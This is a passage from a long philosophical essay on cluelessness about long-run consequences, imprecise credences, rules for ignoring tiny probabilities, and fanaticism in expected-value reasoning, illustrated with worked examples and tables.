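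Over a long list, the differences may partly offset each other even if no single pair balances. If each of 400 scenarios leaves a difference of one expected life, and each difference is equally likely to favour acting or refraining, the total will typically be about 20 lives instead of 400. The offsetting is much weaker if a few differences are far larger than the rest. It fails if the person making the list looked mainly for ways acting could go wrong, because most of the differences will then favour refraining.

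## Whether unknown good and bad consequences cancel out

People can weigh a scenario against its opposite only if somebody has thought of both. Most of an act's consequences are unforeseen, and these could matter far more than all the disasters anyone has listed.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that the unforeseeable consequences of our actions far outweigh the foreseeable ones. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in southern Germany and on a whim spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy leads to millions of deaths.

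Far smaller acts can have effects on this scale. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) uses the example of helping an old lady across a road. This holds up other people by a few seconds, and some of them may be about to conceive a child. Even so short a delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so the parents have a different child. That child makes different choices, holds up different people and has different descendants, and the changes keep spreading.

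Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument as follows. The foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny fraction of its actual ones, so if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. They couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since they plainly can, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false. But anyone who gives consequences some weight has a similar problem, because they need some idea of which act has better consequences.

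### Whether distant effects fade

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects shrink with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this view because the number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow with each generation.

Shiller defends a version of Moore's view that depends on some events being truly random. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the card is no more likely to be on top afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's own birth possible without changing the chance that the twentieth century would produce somebody just like him.

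This is a good reason to doubt that helping an old lady makes a future genocide much more likely. But it doesn't show that the change in probability is exactly zero, and a tiny change is enough to matter when the stakes are vast.

### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

Unforeseen good and bad effects almost certainly don't actually cancel out. Suppose an act saves one life and also has a million independent side effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one. The side effects will typically add up to a net gain or loss of around 1,000 lives, because the spread of their total grows with the square root of their number. The act will turn out better than doing nothing only about 50.04% of the time.

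The unknown good and bad consequences cancel in expectation. Each side effect adds half an expected life and subtracts half, so the act is still worth one expected life. Greaves argues that helping an old lady cross the road is like this. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible and otherwise identical story in which not helping her does.

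Lenman had objected that this reply depends on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities should get equal probability if the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied without restriction. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give red a probability of one half, by comparing it with "not red", or one tenth, by comparing it with nine other colours.

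Greaves replies that this only shows the principle needs limits. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should surely give heads 50%, and statisticians interpreting a medical trial often start by treating the possibilities as equally likely. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic that the principle can be defended, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

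Lenman also called it "a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero based on total ignorance like one based on knowing that nothing important will happen. Chappell's reply, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagines a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can find out which. People should care enormously about what the box does and wish they knew more, but this gives them no reason to open it or to leave it shut. If opening it would also save a child, they should open it. Chappell adds that the child's life doesn't become less valuable because much more is at stake elsewhere.

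I think this answers Lenman for acts like helping someone across a road, because nothing links the act to good distant effects any more than to bad ones, as with the typed letters earlier.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the road "simple" and contrasts them with "complex" ones. In a complex case, we have real reasons to think that one act has much better long-run effects, and different reasons to think that the alternative does. Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other.

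Her main example is giving money for bed nets to prevent malaria. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares this with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. A net costs about $4.50 to buy and distribute, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. An average wish costs about $7,500. If only the direct effects count, nets are clearly better.

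But saving children also affects population size. More children survive, but their parents may decide to have fewer, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and that change could matter more than all the lives the nets save.

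Any story in which moving your hand to the left causes a hurricane has an exact counterpart in which keeping it still does. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not symmetrical in this way, because they rest on different evidence, so symmetry can't show that they cancel out. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require a 50% credence in each side whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

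The boundary between the two kinds of case is less clear than the examples suggest. Helping an old lady might inspire onlookers to be kinder, or make a driver late for something important, and these are also specific reasons with no exact counterpart. Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

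Greaves herself notes that complex cases are common. When people choose jobs, decide whether to have children or vote on going to war, they face strong arguments on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them. Most of them don't feel paralysed, so perhaps charity donors shouldn't either.

### Credences that cover a range

The traditional answer is to make a precise estimate of every long-term effect anyway, an approach that *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes as orthodox. The alternative is to have an imprecise credence, which means that someone who can't justify choosing 45% over 55% keeps both, along with every other probability the evidence allows.

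Suppose a donation saves one life directly, and its side effects either save 100 more lives, with probability p, or cause 100 deaths. The expected value is 1 + 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 99. In the last column, a small improvement to the donation saves one more life for certain.

| Chance that the side effects are good | Expected lives saved by donating | Expected lives saved after the improvement |
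|---|---|---|
| 40% | −19 | −18 |
| 49.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 21 | 22 |

The main difference between thinking that two options are equally good and having no view on which is better is that a small improvement to one option settles the choice only in the first case. Someone whose credence is exactly 49.5% is indifferent between donating and doing nothing, so saving one extra life is enough to make them donate. For someone whose credence covers the range from 40% to 60%, the expected value of donating ranges from −19 to 21 lives. Saving one extra life shifts that range to −18 to 22, which still includes both harm and benefit. Donating would have to save more than 19 extra lives to settle the choice.

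The calculation assumes what Mogensen calls the maximality rule. Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value at every probability in their range. Mogensen claims only that the rule is too plausible to rule out.

The maximality rule compares options one probability at a time, which answers the common objection that two ranges can overlap even when one option is obviously better. For example, a donation worth −18 to 22 lives is clearly better than the same donation worth −19 to 21, and the rule ranks it higher because it is worth one more life at each probability. Donating and doing nothing are still incomparable, because donating is better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others.

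A drawback of the rule is that it can let a person turn down a guaranteed profit. Mogensen illustrates this with a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if a person's credence in the claim runs from 30% to 70%, each bet alone might have a positive or a negative expected value, so the rule allows them to refuse each in turn. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that the rule doesn't require anyone to refuse, and that someone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both.

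The argument about charities also depends on how wide the range of probabilities is. If the probability that the side effects are good lies between 50% and 60%, donating is better at every value in that range. Mogensen admits that he has no proof that a reasonable person's range must be wide enough to leave the choice between the two charities open, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous to support a narrower one.

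### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Mogensen's examples are effects that people know about but can't weigh. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of posts about effects that people haven't thought of, or have thought of only vaguely. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that intuition doesn't allow for these effects precisely enough to compare two plans. DiGiovanni's later summary of the argument reduces it to three premises:

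1. To prefer act A to act B for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs a reason to expect that A would have the higher expected value if they could take every consequence into account. It isn't enough that A seems good.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is too vague, they have no reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same. They should then treat A and B as incomparable and not force themselves to make a best guess.
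3. People's understanding of the total consequences is always this vague, largely because so many possibilities haven't occurred to them.

If all three are true, nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. People may still have other reasons to act, such as keeping a promise or caring about the people in front of them.

Some people would reply to the second premise that unknown effects cancel out, so only the known ones matter. DiGiovanni answers that a total of exactly zero for the unknown effects is also an estimate and needs support like any other, which resembles Greaves's point about complex cases. In a comment on *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, DiGiovanni argued that choosing one precise credence over many others means choosing it for no reason.

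The third premise would be absurd for everyday goals. A person who eats a sandwich can't list every way it might kill them, yet they can be confident that it won't. DiGiovanni says this is because people understand how sandwiches work and have safely eaten a great many. People have neither advantage when predicting effects on the whole future. For example, they don't know what civilisations in space would be like and have never been able to check a prediction about one.

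DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has shown that intuitions about the overall effect are even slightly better than chance, though people may feel that theirs must be. An intuition might reflect real knowledge, but it might also reflect what a person hopes, what their friends believe or which examples come easily to mind. To conclude that it beats chance, the person would have to weigh these influences against each other, which brings back the original problem.

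The argument is much weaker for someone who counts only effects in the next few decades. Cancelling an experiment that might kill everyone could have unforeseen effects over the following 20 years, but people have some experience of what happens when an experiment doesn't go ahead.

### Chappell's defence of best guesses

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell which act is best. But he thinks DiGiovanni's conclusion goes much further, because it implies that nobody could form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. He would rather make a fallible best guess and stay open to correction.

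He also distinguishes between how to find a credence and which credence the evidence supports. Someone may have no method for choosing between 48% and 52%, but the evidence could still support one more than the other. Philosophers also have no reliable method for finding true answers, but they don't conclude that they should believe nothing.

Chappell's broadest argument is that people should be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all three premises are true. If someone gives each premise an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. Chappell is much more than 51% confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world in expectation, so he thinks at least one premise must be false.

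A commenter replied by imagining an "Anti-Richard", whose best guess is that nuclear war would be good because the survivors would be more peaceful. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell's guess over that one. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. In the end, people have to judge which view has better reasons behind it.

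This shows that a view can depend on judgement without being arbitrary, but not that people's judgement is any good on this subject. People who expect the future to resemble the past have at least seen many such predictions succeed, whereas nobody has seen how an act turned out over a million years.

Chappell also argues against the first premise, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. A coin toss decides which ticket goes into which of two closed bags, and someone adds $20 to the bag on the right. You should take the bag on the right, even though you know you would have no preference if you could see inside. So people can have a good reason to choose something without expecting that they would prefer it if they knew more.

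The example is convincing, but the coin makes the two bags symmetrical apart from the $20. The example therefore supports helping the old lady more than buying nets, because what people know about buying nets differs from what they know about the alternative. Chappell accepts that the answer is a judgement call when someone can see conflicting considerations.

### Whether unknown effects point the same way as known ones

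Chappell also proposes that acts that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. He calls this "Value Correlation" and regards it as common sense. Saving people's lives and helping them pursue their own goals probably leaves the world better able to deal with later problems, though there will be many exceptions.

If this is right, even a weak correlation can be decisive. In the donation example, a 51% chance that the side effects are good adds two expected lives to the one saved directly. If the side effects could save or cost a million lives instead of 100, the same 51% would add 20,000. But a 49% chance would subtract 20,000. Someone with an imprecise credence can therefore rely on a very weak correlation, but only if they are confident that it isn't negative, which means ruling out every probability noticeably below 50%.

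Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, makes a related argument from statistics. People can't trace the effects of a single act, but they may have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to have better results than others. For example, a country where few children die may do better for several generations than a similar country where many do.

The same commenter gave a reason to doubt that the correlation settles much. Humans harm huge numbers of farmed animals, so an act that benefits humans in the short run might do more harm than good overall. Chappell presumably doesn't infer from this that human extinction would be good, so he must be weighing short-run effects against other considerations. In that case, the correlation is one more consideration, and DiGiovanni's question about how to weigh them remains.

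### Degrees of preference

Another reply keeps the imprecise credences but rejects the maximality rule. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines an act whose expected value runs from just below zero to 1,000,000. The rule gives no reason to prefer this act to doing nothing, even if only one of the many admissible probability assignments makes it slightly worse. Trivial evidence that moved the lower end just above zero would produce a full preference. Vinding thinks that preferences should come in degrees and that the preference for this act should have a high degree.

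One simple way to do this is to compare the midpoints of the ranges. A judge in an essay competition Vinding entered objected that this can reverse a ranking for no good reason. The table illustrates this objection with Vinding's numbers. Each numbered column gives expected values under one admissible way to assign probabilities, and the last two rows add the same background event to both acts.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of the range |
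|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with the background event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint at first and B does afterwards, even though the background event happens whichever act the person chooses. Vinding replied that the reversal might be reasonable, since people care about the total outcome, and that other graded rules might avoid it. But it is hard to see why something the choice doesn't affect should change which act is better.

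DiGiovanni, also a judge, made the more basic objection that for acts that affect the whole future, the ends of the range may be too vague for anybody to say whether the possible benefit is larger than the possible harm. Vinding's case against the maximality rule is strong when a range is clearly lopsided, as in the example that runs from just below zero to 1,000,000, but it doesn't show that the range for a real act is lopsided.

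Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays criticising the case for cluelessness, and that Vinding's tied for second place. The judges said none had significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the replies fail, because two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni.

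### What evidence could help

The most useful evidence would be how often new discoveries have reversed people's views about which acts do good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. DiGiovanni gives a more recent example. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems kind, but it may increase suffering if people switch from eating pigs to a much larger number of small animals.

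Suppose each important discovery has the same independent chance r of reversing the current verdict. After k discoveries, the verdict will match today's if the number of reversals is even, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2r)ᵏ) / 2.

| Chance that each discovery reverses the verdict | Today's verdict stands after 1 discovery | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 51% |
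| 30% | 70% | 51% | Just over 50% |

Today's verdict can therefore be useful even if reversals are frequent. As long as each discovery is more likely to preserve the verdict than to reverse it, the verdict stays slightly better than chance, and with large stakes that could be enough to justify acting on it. But if each new consideration outweighs everything before it and is equally likely to point either way, each has a 50% chance of reversing the verdict, and the current verdict is no evidence about the final one. A measured reversal rate well below 50% would support Chappell, while a rate close to 50%, or one that nobody could estimate precisely, would support DiGiovanni.

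Nobody seems to have measured this rate. A list of famous reversals would overstate it, because people remember surprises and forget the many discoveries that changed nothing. A fairer test would start with plans people wrote decades ago and count every important consideration that came up later. Even this would miss considerations nobody has discovered yet.

Forecasting records provide some indirect evidence. Lewis argues that forecasters' quick guesses about complicated political events comfortably beat chance, even though they can't list everything that might matter. DiGiovanni replies that these events depend on familiar human behaviour, and that good forecasters disagree enormously about less familiar risks, as the 2022 tournament showed. Researchers could narrow this dispute by testing how well people predict whether a policy will do more good than harm after 10, 30 and 50 years. If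 their accuracy fell slowly, guesses about later periods would be more reasonable to trust, but if it fell to chance within 30 years, a guess about the next million years would be hard to defend.

*The Learning Trap*, another essay in the competition, uses computer simulation to compare artificial agents that use precise probabilities with agents that use imprecise ones. A simulation can show which approach does better in a given artificial world. But the programmer has to decide how often hidden effects in that world point the same way as visible ones, and the two sides disagree about how often that happens in reality.

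## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Some philosophers would respond to Pascal's mugger by changing how people make decisions, not the probabilities they assign. The simplest change is a threshold rule, under which people treat very small probabilities as zero when they decide.

### The rule and the proposed numbers

Someone who follows the rule picks a threshold, such as one in a million, and evaluates each option in three steps:

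1. Leave out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
2. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
3. Calculate the expected value from these.

They then choose the option with the highest result. This is the simplest of several versions of the rule that Kosonen (2022) compares in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring tiny probabilities in the early eighteenth century in response to the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4 and so on), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. If the player ignores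 results less likely than one in a million, only games of up to 19 tosses count, and playing is worth about $19.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Extra chance of dying within a day at 47 compared with 37 | $17 |
| Borel | 1 in a million | Negligible in one person's life | $19 |
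| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About as likely as 50 or 51 tails in a row | $50 |

Buffon and Condorcet, two eighteenth-century French scholars, looked for risks of death that reasonable people ignore every day. The twentieth-century mathematician Émile Borel suggested thresholds much lower than one in a million for matters that affect the whole Earth. The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks each person can choose their own threshold, within reason.

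The highest of these thresholds is 200 billion times the lowest. For a disaster that would kill 7 billion people, Buffon's threshold allows people to ignore up to 700,000 expected deaths, while Monton's allows them to ignore only a few millionths of one death. Monton's threshold therefore hardly affects an ordinary list of disasters, but it matters for Pascal's mugging and for estimates that include vast numbers of future people.

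*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends ignoring tiny probabilities on the grounds that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. An AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography reverses the paper's position by presenting fanaticism as inescapable.

Other ways of setting a threshold have problems too. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) goes through several that the philosopher Martin Peterson had rejected. One is to ignore artificial risks that are no larger than natural ones, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Another is to ignore risks whose effects nobody could detect. Suppose a chemical raises people's chance of dying from some disease by half a percentage point. If almost nobody had the disease before, doctors can identify the victims. If it already killed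 10% of people, random variation hides the same number of extra deaths, so the rule would ignore them. Peterson preferred a vague threshold, since there is no reason to ignore a risk of one in a million but not one 0.001% larger.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in a million and faces 10,000 independent ways for humanity to die out, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million. They would ignore all of them, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 0.5%, which means 35 million expected deaths. If the same danger came from a single source, they would count it in full.

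The same thing can happen when many people each make one decision. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Say there are ten million systems, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of success. If all the operators fire, the chance that at least one hits the asteroid is over 99%. But each operator's own chance of success is below the threshold, so operators who follow the rule won't make even a small sacrifice to fire, and nobody fires.

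In another of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. If the crowd has two million people and the bullet is sure to hit one of them, each person's risk is about one in two million. Under the rule, that risk counts as zero and everyone gets a moment of excitement, so the shot seems good for each person even though it is certain to injure somebody.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how many people face it. If 100 people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. In a population of 10²⁰, a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would mean 100 million deaths on average, though Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a risk of that size was negligible.

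A threshold that depends on the size of the group leads to a dilemma. Suppose a chemical is almost certain to kill one person in a country, but the risk in any one town is tiny. If each town applies the rule separately, they all ignore the chemical, and together they ignore a nearly certain death. If the rule is applied to the whole country, the risk counts. Lundgren and Stefánsson think the answer for the whole country is right, but that applying the rule at this level is usually too difficult.

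### Splitting one risk into negligible parts

The rule's results also depend on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of a fire in the next year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that the fire starts in any particular minute is about one in 5 million. If a fire starting in each minute counts as a separate outcome, every one of these outcomes is below a one-in-a-million threshold, and someone following the rule would ignore the whole 10% risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any method of ignoring improbable possibilities depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

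The most obvious remedy, according to Kosonen, is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. The minute the fire starts then makes no difference if the damage is the same. But if a later fire does slightly more damage, each minute again produces a different outcome. Kosonen gives the extreme example of a dart that could land on any point of a board whose points all have different values. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, but the player shouldn't ignore them all.

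Even with a fixed list of outcomes, the rule can rank a worse option as equal to a better one. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk analyst comparing two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If that chance is below the threshold, the analyst has to call the paints equally safe.

Using tiny probabilities only to break ties would give the right answer about the paints, but Kosonen shows that it fails in other cases, such as one where someone draws a random number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 3%.

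| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ticket B never pays less than A, and it pays more if the number is 50. But the chance of winning $100 is only 1% with A and 2% with B, so the rule leaves out the $100 prize for both. Of the numbers that remain, 50 out of 99 win with A and 49 out of 98 win with B, so A is worth $5.05 and B is worth $5.00. The rule therefore ranks the worse ticket higher, and a tie-breaker would not apply because the two values differ.

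Ignoring unlikely events instead of unlikely outcomes gives the right answer for these tickets, but it can make people's preferences circular. Suppose people now ignore events with a probability below 2%. Ticket C pays $1,000 for the numbers 1 and 2, D always pays $10, and E pays $1,000 for the number 1 and $1 for all the others. C beats D because a 2% chance of $1,000 is large enough to count. D beats E because people ignore the 1% chance of drawing a 1, and D pays more for every other number. When people compare E with C, the numbers 1 and 2 have to be separate events because E pays different amounts for them. Each has a 1% chance, so people ignore both, and E beats C because it pays $1 for every other number while C pays nothing.

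### Three repairs

One fix is to add up all the risks of a choice before applying the threshold. Someone deciding about the 10,000 disasters together would then count the full 0.5%, and the factory's owner would count the full 10%. But this doesn't work for the asteroid operators, who each make a separate choice, or for a person who makes the same choice repeatedly. A one-in-two-million risk of death, taken every day for 50 years, adds up to about 0.9%.

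The threshold could instead apply to a whole lifetime. This has some logic, because a common argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses even out in the long run, and a lifetime is the longest run a person has. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, suggests that probabilities below such a threshold violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that its definition is still somewhat arbitrary.

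Counting over a lifetime requires people to predict every similar risk they will ever take. Lundgren and Stefánsson make this point about a regulator, who would have to consider a new chemical and every other chemical that might later come into use. This forecasting would take effort that the rule was supposed to save. People could also have to treat identical risks differently. A young driver with thousands of trips ahead would have to count the danger of today's trip, while someone making their last trip could ignore the same danger.

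Including other people's choices when comparing a probability with the threshold leads to a similar oddity. The operator of an anti-asteroid system should then fire if ten million others can fire too, but not if theirs is the only system, even though their own chance of hitting the asteroid is the same in both cases.

The third repair ranks all of a choice's possible results from worst to best and discounts only the extremes. In one version that Kosonen describes, the person finds the worst result for which the chance of that result or a worse one reaches the threshold. They treat anything worse as no worse than that result, and do the same in reverse for the best results. This method adds together the chances of thousands of slightly different fires, so the person chooses the better ticket.

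But the answer can depend on unrelated possibilities. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-1,000 chance of going to heaven already has a non-negligible chance of a reward as large as the one a mugger offers. The mugger's reward is then no longer extreme, so they have to count it. Measuring results as gains and losses compared with doing nothing would avoid this, but then each of the 10,000 disasters would again be negligible when considered alone.

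Kosonen thinks a more serious problem is that someone can exploit people who follow such rules. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Ticket F pays $100 for guessing at least five of seven lottery numbers correctly, which has a one-in-1,000 chance. Ticket G pays $10 million for guessing all seven. The chance of guessing all seven is one in 10 million at the start, but one in 10,000 for someone who already has five right.

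The holder initially values F at 10 cents and G at nothing. If they get five numbers right, they will value G at $1,000 and swap F for it. They can foresee this, and because G is worthless to them now, they would pay 5 cents to stop anyone offering the swap. But they could have kept F without paying by refusing the swap later. They might avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but Kosonen argues that combining the rule with such plans has unacceptable results of its own.

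Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore either leads to verdicts about as fanatical as before or makes preferences circular. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove that every theory of how to value gambles, not just threshold rules, has at least one of three unattractive features. They introduce the result with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further deal multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1%.

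| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each deal looks much better than the one before, but anyone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. The three features correspond to three possible responses:

- A reckless theory ranks the last deal above the first. For any sure gain and any probability above zero, there is some finite gain large enough that the gamble is better.
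- A timid theory rejects one of the deals along the way. At some point, no increase in the gain, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory ranks each deal above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The proof follows the story:

1. Start with any sure gain.
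2. If the theory isn't timid, there is a larger gain that more than makes up for a slight drop in probability. The new gamble is therefore better than the sure gain.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as small as you like. This takes a finite number of steps.
4. If the theory is transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure gain, so the theory is reckless.

A threshold rule is timid, but this doesn't save the dying person. Suppose they use a threshold of one in a million and otherwise maximise expected years. They will accept 13,808 deals and refuse the next, because its probability is just below the threshold. That leaves them with a chance of just over one in a million of living. With Monton's threshold they would accept 35,214 deals. To avoid this, they would need a threshold so high that they would also ignore serious everyday risks.

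Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of each deal and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But if they would pay to get the first ticket back, the devil can take them through the same deals again and charge them each time. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, but don't conclude from this that transitivity is false.

### Fanaticism

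Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain is better than a certain modest gain. This is almost exactly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible, so it has a higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

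Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should save the life. But people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In other research, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

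This weakens the case against fanaticism but doesn't give a reason to accept it. One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns people whom the choice can't affect, and Kosonen presents a similar one that works with small numbers. Suppose a safe option adds one happy life for certain, and a risky option has a 10% chance of adding 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of having no happy lives, and a 9% chance of each number from 1 to 10. The risky option succeeds exactly when the distant planet has none. The table shows the total number of happy lives.

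| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Risky option | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving 1% of the probability from one life to 11, so it gives the better range of totals. If the distant planet makes no difference to what people should do on Earth, the risky option must also be better by itself. The same construction works with a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a billion and one lives.

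Someone who rejects this conclusion has to let the distant planet influence the choice. In Wilkinson's version, a donor's choice between charities could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may not rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

However, nobody can apply the principle about distant planets to every gamble. Kosonen explains Jeffrey Russell's proof of this, which uses a St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives and a worse game that always pays one life less. According to the principle, playing the better game both here and on a distant planet should be better than playing the worse game in both places.

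Suppose one series of tosses decides both of the better games, so both pay the same prize. The worse games also depend on a second coin. If it lands heads, the nearby game pays one life and the distant game pays one life less than twice the better game's prize. If it lands tails, the payments are swapped. Each worse game still has the right probabilities (a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, and so on), but together the two always pay as much as the two better games combined. Defenders of fanaticism therefore need a reason to trust the principle for simple gambles when it fails for infinite ones, and Kosonen doesn't see what that reason would be.

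Fanaticism also undermines the argument that maximising expected value works best in the long run. In one of Kosonen's stories, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terrible pain for 50 years, after which he will make the offer again. The chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but heads would create so many happy planets that accepting each offer maximises expected value. People who maximise expected value will therefore keep accepting, and will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

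Fanatics can also be exploited. They value a St Petersburg game above any prize it can pay, so whatever they win, they would pay $100 to exchange it for a new game. If they start with a slightly better version of the game, they can foresee that they will make this exchange and lose by it, so they would pay $50 in advance to prevent it. This is the same kind of loss as with the lottery tickets, so such money pumps are not a reason to prefer fanaticism to a threshold.

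### Putting a limit on value

The most common alternative in decision theory is bounded utility, the limit on value that de Blanc suggested. Kosonen notes that standard sets of axioms for expected utility require such a limit. With bounded utility, the devil's deals eventually stop being attractive because the extra years add almost no value. This is a form of timidity, but it has an explanation, whereas a threshold rule ignores the extra years once their probability drops too low.

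The explanation is more convincing for some goods than for others. A person might get less and less from extra years of life, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering. In a case that Kosonen discusses, a chance of giving one more person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of creating a huge number of additional miserable lives if enough people are already suffering.

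Bounded utility can also make a choice depend on the distant past. Suppose the value of N billion happy lives is N/(N + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Historians think there is an 80% chance that 990 billion happy lives have already been lived and a 20% chance that there have been only 10 billion. One project will create 1,000 billion more happy lives in the first case. Another will create one billion more in the second.

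| | Large past (80%) | Small past (20%) | Expected gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before either project | 0.990 | 0.500 | |
| Gain from creating 1,000 billion lives in a large past | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| Gain from creating 1 billion lives in a small past | 0 | 0.024 | 0.0048 |

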